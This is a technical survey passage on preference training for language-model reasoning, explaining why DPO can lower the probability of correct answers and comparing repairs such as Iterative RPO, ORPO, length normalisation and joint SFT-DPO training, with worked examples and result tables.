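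Later researchers mostly kept the step-level pair and changed how they built it. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues argued that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and depends on people or GPT-4 to find it, so they trained a separate model to score all the steps. *GPO* (2025) extended the theoretical link with advantages and reported higher scores from training on critical steps than from plain DPO. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still used Step-DPO but replaced GPT-4 with an automatic scorer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an extension to agents, in which researchers identify the action that caused a long task to fail and pair it with a corrected one.

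Another objection to all the methods that train on a fixed set of pairs is that they limit exploration. *CPL* (2024) argues that repairing the first error explores too few of the possible solutions. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes the broader point that DPO can't discover good solutions beyond those in its data without new samples during training. SPIN partly avoids this by generating new answers each round, but it uses them only as examples to reject.

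## 2024: why preference training could lower accuracy, and the repairs

Hwang et al. and Setlur et al. had seen little or no gain from DPO on whole solutions. Other groups found in the same year that it could make a model worse at reasoning. Much of the explanation involves likelihood displacement, and several repairs work by keeping the probability of the chosen answers from falling.

### How the loss improves while the right answer becomes less likely

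Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen answer in a pair is a correct solution. After some training, the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 2 and the rejected answer's by 20. The margin is $-2-(-20) = 18$ and the scaled margin is 1.8, so the loss has dropped from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(1.8) = 0.153$. But a fall of 2 in log-probability divides the probability by $e^2$, about 7.4, so the model is now about seven times less likely to write the correct solution. The weight on the pair, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, has also shrunk from 0.50 to 0.14, so further training on it will do little to reverse the damage.

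When the chosen answer loses probability, other answers gain it, and the loss function doesn't control which ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A benign outcome is quite likely for a chat reply, since many replies to a request are acceptable, but less likely for a mathematics problem, which has far more wrong solutions than right ones.

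DPO can also lower the probability of the correct solution in a reasoning pair because the two solutions may share most of their tokens. Suppose both solutions to the problem about Natalia's clips begin with 48/2 = 24, then one continues "48+24 = 72 clips altogether" and the other "48−24 = 24 clips altogether". The identical opening cancels out, but after the solutions diverge, the same words appear in nearly the same context, and DPO tries to make them more likely in one solution and less likely in the other. Both updates act on largely the same parameters, so making the wrong solution less likely also makes the right one less likely.

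The upward push on a chosen token and the downward push on a rejected one can differ in size. Raising or lowering a token's log-probability moves its logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If SFT has already brought a chosen token to 95%, the upward push on its logit is proportional to 0.05, while a rejected token at 20% receives a downward push proportional to 0.80.

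### Eurus: three preference losses on the same pairs

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of three preference losses, DPO, KTO and NCA (noise contrastive alignment), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. They built UltraInteract, which has 86,000 problems in mathematics, code and logic and 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Stronger models, mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 for harder cases, wrote the answers, and the researchers checked the answers against known solutions. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 287,000 correct answers, mixed with general instruction data, to make Eurus. They then trained Eurus separately with each loss on the UltraInteract pairs plus 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. KTO and NCA take account of each answer's own reward as well as the gap between answers.

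| Eurus 7B, accuracy (%) | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then KTO | SFT, then NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 52.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 54.9 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 55.5 | 50.6 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| LeetCode (programming contests) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
| Mathematics over several turns | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |

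DPO lowered the model's average score by 2 points and its LeetCode score by more than half. At 70 billion parameters, DPO training failed outright, while the average rose from 57.1 to 58.4 with KTO and to 59.0 with NCA.

The average gains from KTO and NCA come partly from two of the twelve tests, which let the model revise its work over several turns. The preference stage included multi-turn data that the SFT stage had left out, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this data contributed to the gains. On the other ten tests, KTO's average gain over SFT is only 0.8 points and NCA's is 0.3, while DPO's average loss grows to 3.3.

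To explain the difference, Yuan and colleagues tracked each answer's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, during training. Under all three losses, the rejected answers' rewards fell and the margin between chosen and rejected answers widened. The chosen answers' rewards rose under KTO and NCA but fell below zero under DPO. At the end of training, KTO had the highest chosen reward and DPO the lowest, the same order as their average scores. They concluded that reasoning benefits from raising the chosen answer's probability in absolute terms, because correct answers are so few. Comparing three losses on one dataset can't establish this, because the losses also differ in other ways.

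They found some further support in a separate reward model. To the usual Bradley-Terry loss they added two terms, which push the chosen answer's reward above zero and the rejected answer's below it:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The reward model scored 87.0 with these terms and 77.5 without them on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer. This shows that absolute scores help a model judge solutions, which is a different task from writing them.

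### Competing explanations for the fall

Pal and colleagues had already described the problem in February 2024, in the paper that introduced the Smaug model. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal's team attributed it to pairs with a small edit distance, in which the two answers differ by only a few words. Their fix was DPO-Positive, one of several preference losses with an added term that supports the chosen answer much as SFT would.

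*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studied how training on one answer changes the model's predictions for others, and identified a "squeezing effect". As *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises it, DPO moves probability from almost every answer to the one that was already most likely under the model.

For example, four possible next tokens might have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%. A step that only lowers the log-probability of one token, whose probability is $p$, reduces its logit by $1-p$ and raises each other token's logit by that other token's probability, so the most likely of the others gains most. The table shows the result of one large step.

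| Next token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 36% |
| C | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D, which was already improbable, frees almost no probability, but it also shifts some probability from B and C to A. If the correct solution needs B, that solution becomes less likely. Pushing down A instead makes B more likely. The harm therefore depends on how probable the rejected token already was, which later became an argument for on-policy pairs.

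This account works best after the two solutions have diverged. If the chosen and rejected tokens are at the same position, DPO directly raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's, so in this simple picture the chosen token must become more probable. Razin and colleagues showed that in real models it often doesn't. They used questions about whether the model agrees with a statement, each with one-token chosen and rejected answers, and trained with DPO on a single prompt at a time. With "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one, the largest fall in the probability of "No" during training averaged 0.84 over ten runs for OLMo-1B (from 0.85 to 0.01) and 0.21 for Gemma-2B. The tokens that became more probable included forms of "Yes".

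Their explanation uses the vectors inside the model. A language model summarises the text so far as a hidden vector $h$, and the logit of token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector, $W_z$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so with the token vectors held fixed, each logit changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \big\rangle$$

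Suppose the vectors are (1, 1) for "No", (1.5, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1). Adding this difference to $h$ once lowers the logit of "Never" by 0.75 and raises the logit of "No" by 0.5, but it raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.5. If the model began with 60% on "No", 35% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", it ends with about 38% on "No", 61% on "Yes" and 1% on "Never". The first coordinate represents negation and is larger for "Never" than for "No", so the difference between them points towards "Yes".

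For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model produces along the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. They tested this by sorting UltraFeedback pairs by score and training separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring group the chosen answers became more likely. When they sorted the same data by edit distance instead, the chosen answers gained probability in almost every group. This result is evidence against Pal and colleagues' explanation as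 a general rule, but UltraFeedback contains chat replies, so it is weaker evidence about mathematical solutions that differ in a few digits.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* also reports a more sweeping argument, that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen answers' probability. It starts from the average change in log-probability over answers sampled from the reference model:

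$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

Any change to the model makes the reference model's typical answers less likely on average, and after SFT on the chosen answers, the chosen answers are typical. But that average includes both good and bad answers, so the good ones can become more likely if the bad ones fall by more. Razin and colleagues' lowest-scoring pairs are a counterexample to the claim that chosen answers "inevitably" become less likely. They also found displacement in base models with no SFT stage, so earlier SFT can't be the only cause.

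*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon and attributes both to the push against rejected answers. It finds that the errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that avoids those directions. Removing the push altogether would be a poor solution. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that the push works against the desired answers early in training but later helps on material unlike the training data, and suggests that it may contribute to DPO's advantage over SFT in generalising.

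### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

A more direct repair is to keep the DPO loss and add a likelihood term, an SFT loss on the chosen answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, combined this with repeated sampling from the model itself. Their method, Iterative RPO, needs problems with known final answers but no worked solutions. Each round has four steps:

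1. The current model, $\pi_t$, writes many solutions to every training problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. For GSM8K the researchers sampled 30 per problem.
2. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and sorts the solutions into correct and incorrect.
3. The researchers pair correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to 10 pairs per GSM8K problem. They skip problems that the model always solves. If it never solves one, they can use the dataset's own solution as the chosen answer.
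4. They train $\pi_t$ on these pairs to produce $\pi_{t+1}$, which writes the solutions for the next round.

The loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}\right) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The first part is the DPO loss, with the previous round's model as the reference. The second is the likelihood term, where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Pang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and, for GSM8K, $\beta = 0.1$.

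The opening example shows how this changes the result. Suppose the correct solution has 60 tokens and starts at a log-probability of −60, while the rejected answer starts at −50. The two outcomes below have the same margin.

| | Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | Likelihood term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −50 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 1.693 |
| Both fall | −62 | −70 | 0.153 | 1.033 | 1.186 |
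| Chosen rises | −58 | −66 | 0.153 | 0.967 | 1.120 |

DPO's loss is the same in the last two rows, but the combined loss is lower in the row where the chosen answer becomes more likely. The difference is small, and displacement still reduces the combined loss. The likelihood term matters more as training continues, because its pull on the chosen answer doesn't weaken as the margin grows. That pull stays at 1/60, or about 0.017, per unit of the chosen answer's log-probability, while DPO's upward pull falls from 0.05 to 0.014 by the time the margin reaches 18.

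The researchers started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and trained it separately on GSM8K, MATH and ARC, with four rounds on GSM8K and three on each of the others.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO without the likelihood term | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
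| Iterative RPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Iterative RPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Iterative RPO, round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Iterative RPO, round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

The fairest comparisons use the first round, where every method has the same pairs. In that round, adding the likelihood term to plain DPO raises GSM8K accuracy by 11.3 points. Running SFT first and DPO afterwards does slightly worse than DPO alone, so supervised training on the chosen answers has to continue during preference training.

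Training on the rejected answers as well raised accuracy by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC compared with SFT on the chosen answers alone, but by only 0.9 on MATH, where sampling error could account for the whole difference. SFT on correct solutions made the incorrect ones more likely too, and the two groups ended up with similar log-probabilities, which Pang and colleagues offer as an explanation for SFT's weaker results. Much of what SFT taught, such as the style in which this model writes out a solution, was probably common to both. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

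Extra data alone doesn't explain the benefit of repeated rounds. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% on GSM8K, while a second round with fresh samples gave 78.0%. The gains shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth, which Pang and colleagues interpret as a limit on how much a model can learn from one fixed set of problems. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among 32 samples, raised the final model's accuracy to 88.7%, compared with 70.7% for the starting model with the same voting. The team ran SFT on the model's own correct solutions for only one round, so the gap between the 65.2% from SFT and the final model's 81.6% without voting overstates what preference pairs add to repeated self-training.

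Likelihood displacement doesn't fully explain the results either. On GSM8K, the chosen answers' log-probabilities fell under plain DPO, most sharply after SFT on those answers, and accuracy suffered. On ARC and MATH, these log-probabilities barely rose under plain DPO, yet DPO beat SFT on ARC and gave no improvement on MATH. Keeping the chosen answer's probability high seems to help on all three tasks, but how that probability changes during training doesn't reliably predict accuracy.

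Razin and colleagues compared adding a likelihood term with selecting better pairs, using refusals of unsafe requests instead of mathematics. They sampled two answers to each request from a model that already refused most of them, and marked refusals as better. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant to raise the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct, but cut it from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a likelihood term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. For reasoning, this suggests discarding pairs whose solutions the model represents in nearly the same way. That conflicts with the advice from step-level methods, whose pairs are useful because they isolate a single mistake. Razin and colleagues did not test reasoning, so their results do not resolve the conflict.

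### Llama 3 and the problem of length

Meta adopted a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2 for Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models. It also removed formatting tokens, such as the markers that end a turn, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer of every pair, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta found that including them could make a model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

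Length causes a related imbalance. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, so a long answer offers more ways to change the margin. Suppose a correct solution has 60 tokens and a rambling wrong one has 200. Raising every chosen token's log-probability by 0.1 adds 6 to the margin, while lowering every rejected token's by 0.1 adds 20. The easiest way to reduce the loss is then to push down the long answer. Length normalisation divides each sum by the number of tokens in its answer:

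$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Both changes in the example now contribute 0.1. Averages are much smaller than sums, so $\beta$ has to be larger to have a comparable effect. SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference model, normalises in the same way, but Iterative RPO normalises only its likelihood term and leaves the DPO term as a sum.

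Razin and colleagues' results give a reason to expect length normalisation to reduce displacement. Pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected answer, while pairs with low scores often had a longer chosen one. Hidden vectors in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. However, the loss still depends on the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities, so both averages can fall together.

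### Whose answers go into the pairs

Besides adding the likelihood term to the loss, another repair is to change where the answers come from. In 2024 Tajwar and colleagues compared preference methods across a range of tasks and found that those which sample from the current model, or lower the probability of bad answers, generally did better than those which only imitate a fixed set of good ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which develops the squeezing analysis, uses the reasoning of the four-token example to explain why sampling helps. An answer the model wrote itself is likely to have a high probability, so lowering it frees probability for other answers. An answer from elsewhere may already be very improbable, and lowering its probability further mostly strengthens the outputs that are already most probable. Over many steps, this can restrict the model to common words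 and phrases and make it repeat itself.

For off-policy pairs, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proposes extending the training data used before DPO to make the rejected answers more probable before DPO pushes them down. The probabilities of other answers then decline more slowly during DPO.

Sampling answers from the model being trained does not guarantee that DPO will avoid these problems, though. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs were sampled this way, as were the first-round GSM8K pairs on which plain DPO lowered the chosen answers' probabilities. Pang and colleagues note that their experiments don't settle whether a likelihood term is needed when other models write the pairs. Results for Eurus, which was trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, suggest that DPO without that term can do badly on such pairs too.

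Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, compared using DPO pairs from small and large models to train newer base models. The paper is mainly about a different method, in which SFT teaches a model to judge pairs of solutions, and DPO is one of its baselines. They ran DPO between SFT on mathematics and a final stage of RLVR. One set of about 70,000 pairs came from Qwen3-235B. The other, of about 68,000, came from Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, close in ability to the models they were training.

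| Average over seven mathematics tests, after RLVR (%) | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO stage | 54.2 | 58.4 |
| DPO on pairs from the 235B model | 50.5 | 58.5 |
| DPO on pairs from small models | 54.8 | 59.3 |

In the 4-billion-parameter runs, DPO on pairs from the small models made the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With pairs from the large model, the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew mostly because the rejected ones became less likely. Li and colleagues suggest that the small model often couldn't reproduce the stronger model's solutions, so DPO did little to make them more likely.

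The explanation fits the theory, but the two sets of pairs differ in other ways besides their source. In nearly half of the 235B pairs, both solutions are correct and the shorter one is the chosen answer, so those pairs train the model to write shorter solutions. Every pair from the small models contrasts a correct solution with an incorrect one. The small-model set also includes problems from an additional collection. Either difference could account for some of the 4.3-point gap at 4 billion parameters. The averages are also noisy, since four of the seven tests together contain only 142 problems, and RLVR after DPO was unstable enough that Li and colleagues reported the best stable checkpoint instead of the final one. Even with the better pairs, adding DPO before RLVR gained less than a point at either size.

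## Since 2024: training on demonstrations and preferences at the same time

Iterative RPO already combines imitation with preference training through its likelihood term, and on GSM8K it worked much better than SFT on the chosen answers followed by plain DPO. If imitation has to continue during the preference stage, a developer may not need two stages. From March 2024, several research groups developed methods for training on demonstrations and preference pairs together, hoping to reduce forgetting and avoid a second training run.

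The preference stage can make the model forget the demonstrations, because it doesn't train on them and is linked to them only through the reference model. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) proved that training on one objective after the other gives a worse compromise than training on both at once. For example, suppose a toy model has a single parameter $\theta$, an SFT loss of $\theta^2$ and a preference loss of $(\theta-1)^2$. SFT brings $\theta$ to 0, and preference training then moves it to 1, which raises the SFT loss from 0 to 1. Training on the sum of the two losses brings $\theta$ to 0.5, where each loss is 0.25 and the total is 0.5 instead of 1.

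In this toy model, a developer could also reach 0.5 by stopping the preference stage halfway. With billions of parameters, the path from one optimum to the other will usually miss the best compromises, but a good stopping point or a larger $\beta$ may come close. The amount of forgetting also matters, and *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) rates it as low in Fernando and colleagues' work, at about 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

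Their remedy is an algorithm that chooses at random at each step, with odds fixed in advance, whether to update the model on a demonstration or on a preference pair. The odds set the balance between the two objectives. Each step computes only one of the two losses, so the total computation is similar to that of training on one and then the other.

Other joint methods do save time. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) timed several methods on the same programming data. SFT took 122 minutes, DPO took 219, and SFT followed by DPO took 344. Their joint method took 219 minutes, about a third less than running the two in sequence. It used as much memory as DPO (101 GB, against 76 GB for SFT) because it still needed a reference model.

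### ORPO: a preference penalty inside SFT

Hong, Lee and Thorne's *ORPO* (2024) removes both the separate SFT stage and the reference model. The name stands for odds ratio preference optimisation. The method works with the average probability per token, $p_\theta(y\mid x) = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$, and converts it to odds, $p_\theta/(1-p_\theta)$. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares many preference losses, gives ORPO's in full:

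$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is a length-normalised SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the chosen answer's odds rise above the rejected answer's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Here is one pair with $\lambda = 0.1$, before and after some training:

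| | $p$ of chosen | $p$ of rejected | SFT part | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.785 |
| After | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.562 |

The SFT term accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the total loss. At this weight, ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, with a mild penalty on the rejected one.

Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities to keep that push mild. They argue that a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected answer's tokens too strongly in a model that hasn't yet adapted to the task. If the chosen answer has an average token probability of 0.6, the rejected answer's must fall to 0.33 for the odds to differ by a factor of three, but to 0.2 for the probabilities to differ by that much. The choice only matters because ORPO averages over tokens. The probability of a whole answer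 is so close to zero that its odds and its probability are practically equal.

ORPO needs two log-probabilities per pair where DPO needs four, but it has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. It also learns only from prompts that have a rejected answer, so a developer with many worked solutions but few preference pairs would have to write rejected answers for the unpaired solutions or leave them out.

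### Adding an SFT loss to DPO

A simpler design, which Iterative RPO and Llama 3 use, adds a likelihood term with weight $\lambda$ to the DPO loss. Zhihan Liu and colleagues gave it a theoretical justification in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (May 2024). Over-optimisation happens when a model exploits errors in the reward it has inferred from limited data, typically by writing answers unlike any that the labellers compared. Liu's team therefore looked for the model that does best under the least favourable reward still consistent with the labels. They measured how favourable a reward is by how far the best possible model would outscore the chosen answers under it:

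$$\underbrace{\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}}_{=\;\beta\log Z(x)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_w)\big]$$

In the derivation of DPO, the maximum equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the reward of the chosen answer equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting the reward from the maximum cancels the shared term and leaves $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi^*(y_w\mid x)]$, which is an SFT loss, plus a constant. Finding a reward that fits the labels and keeps this difference small is therefore the same as minimising DPO's loss plus a weighted SFT loss. This explains why the added term protects the model, but it doesn't give the best weight for a particular task.

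Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, searched for that weight to get a baseline for a different method. They tried $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had SFT on chat data. They stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the SFT loss started out about as large as the DPO loss. The best value on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.03. This test uses a GPT-4 model to compare each answer with one from GPT-4, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

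| | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | Chosen answer more probable than rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO with SFT loss, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |

The gain is small, and the team chose the weight using the same test on which it reports the gain. The result is weak evidence about reasoning in either direction, because likelihood displacement tends to do less harm in chat than in mathematics. Yuan's team tested plain DPO on GSM8K but did not test the mixed loss there.

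*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of data by turning demonstrations into preference data. The method scores each answer by its average log-probability and uses a small set of labelled pairs to find the score that best separates chosen answers from rejected ones. It then treats a demonstration above that threshold as the winner against an imaginary answer, and one below it as the loser. Training starts on the real pairs and gradually shifts weight to the demonstrations. With 1% of UltraFeedback's pairs, the method beat strong baselines that used 10%. This reduces the number of labels needed for chat, where demonstrations vary in quality. The rule looks less suitable for verified solutions, because it could make a correct solution less likely just because the model already gives it a low probability.

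### PAFT: two separate runs, then a merge

*PAFT* (Pentyala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids forgetting by running SFT and DPO separately from the same pretrained model, rather than one after the other. Each run leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that encodes a change to those weights. The method then adds both changes to the original model. The two runs can take place at the same time, which saves time but not computation.

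Merging can spoil both changes. If DPO moved a weight by −0.6 for a good reason and SFT happened to move it by +0.1, their average is −0.25, and most of DPO's change is gone. Pentyala and colleagues found that DPO leaves most weights almost unchanged but SFT alters many of them slightly. They therefore add to the SFT loss a penalty on the total size of its changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\lVert\delta_{\text{SFT}}\rVert_1$$

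Here $\delta_{\text{SFT}}$ is the list of changes and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up their absolute values. With the penalty, over 90% of the changes were practically zero. TIES, one of the merging methods they tried, also drops the smallest changes and, where two runs disagree on a direction, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the general argument for this design, which is that objectives kept apart during training can't interfere with each other.

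The team used the same chat data as Zephyr and reported six standard tests. GSM8K is the one that requires written reasoning:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with penalty | 37.2 | 44.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| SFT with penalty, then DPO | 41.2 | 36.9 |
| SFT and DPO in parallel, TIES merge | 30.7 | 42.9 |
| SFT with penalty and DPO in parallel, TIES merge | 42.8 | 51.9 |

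The penalty clearly helps the merge, and on Llama 3 the merged model beats the sequence by 15 points. Two other results make that lead less convincing. On Mistral, DPO alone scored 43.4%, slightly above every merged model, so adding the SFT run did not improve the GSM8K score. (DPO without SFT had ruined Zephyr's chat format, but these tests don't depend on it.) On Llama 3, the sequence did worse than SFT alone, which suggests that the preference stage was badly tuned. Yuan, Yu and colleagues ran SFT and then DPO on the same base model and the same two datasets and reached 54.7%, higher than any of PAFT's merges. Their Mistral sequence reached 31.5%, below PAFT's. Differences in training settings between two laboratories can therefore change the score as much as the choice between parallel and sequential training.

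### What SFT and DPO have in common

If SFT and DPO pursued the same goal in different notation, training on both at once would seem natural. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that the two do share one underlying form. Their argument relies on the same cancellation as Liu's and has four steps:

1. Assume that whoever wrote the demonstrations was maximising some unknown reward.
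2. For any candidate reward, the best model that stays close to the reference model is the $\pi^*$ from DPO's derivation. Each reward therefore comes with its own best model, and $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ recovers the reward from the model, up to a constant for each prompt.
3. Look for the reward under which the demonstrations do almost as well as the best model could. The gap to minimise is $\beta\log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, with $y$ now a demonstration.
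4. Substitute the reward from step 2. $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels and the SFT loss remains.

On this view, SFT and DPO both adjust the same implicit reward. SFT raises it for the demonstrations relative to everything else the model might write, while DPO raises it for the chosen answer relative to one rejected answer.

This view of the relation is helpful but weaker than it sounds. Any model $\pi$ is the best one under the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so any change to the weights, even a random one, fits the shared form. The derivation also measures the distance between model and demonstrations by total variation, and the algebra then holds only when rewards lie between −½ and ½, a limit that SFT doesn't impose.

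The two losses do coincide, up to a scale factor, when a task has only two possible answers. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the right label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one. If $z$ is the difference between the two labels' logits, the SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Their DPO loss, written without a reference model, is $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, which is the same function with $z$ scaled by $\beta$. The results were close, as one would expect. SFT reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and nine passes of SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. Each figure is from the best checkpoint of a single run. They also had the model continue Shakespeare's sonnets, where DPO improved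 a measure of overlap with the original by at most 0.28 points, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. They didn't try joint training on either task.

For longer answers the losses can pull in different directions, as Wang and colleagues discovered when they tried to combine them. They first trained on a weighted sum, doubling or halving DPO's weight according to how well the model ranked the pairs, and got poor results with every setting. They then cut the SFT data and the preference data into four parts each and alternated between them:

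| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Part 2 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Part 3 | 4.8 | 13.3 |
| Part 4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Every return to SFT wiped out the gain from the DPO part before it, and the last DPO part failed to recover it. The ordinary sequences scored between 15.6% and 21.5%. This doesn't refute Fernando and colleagues, who alternate from one step to the next, so neither objective runs long enough to undo the other's effect. The data may also have contributed to the conflict, since the demonstrations and the preference pairs came from different collections. In Iterative RPO, by contrast, both losses raise the probability of the same answer.

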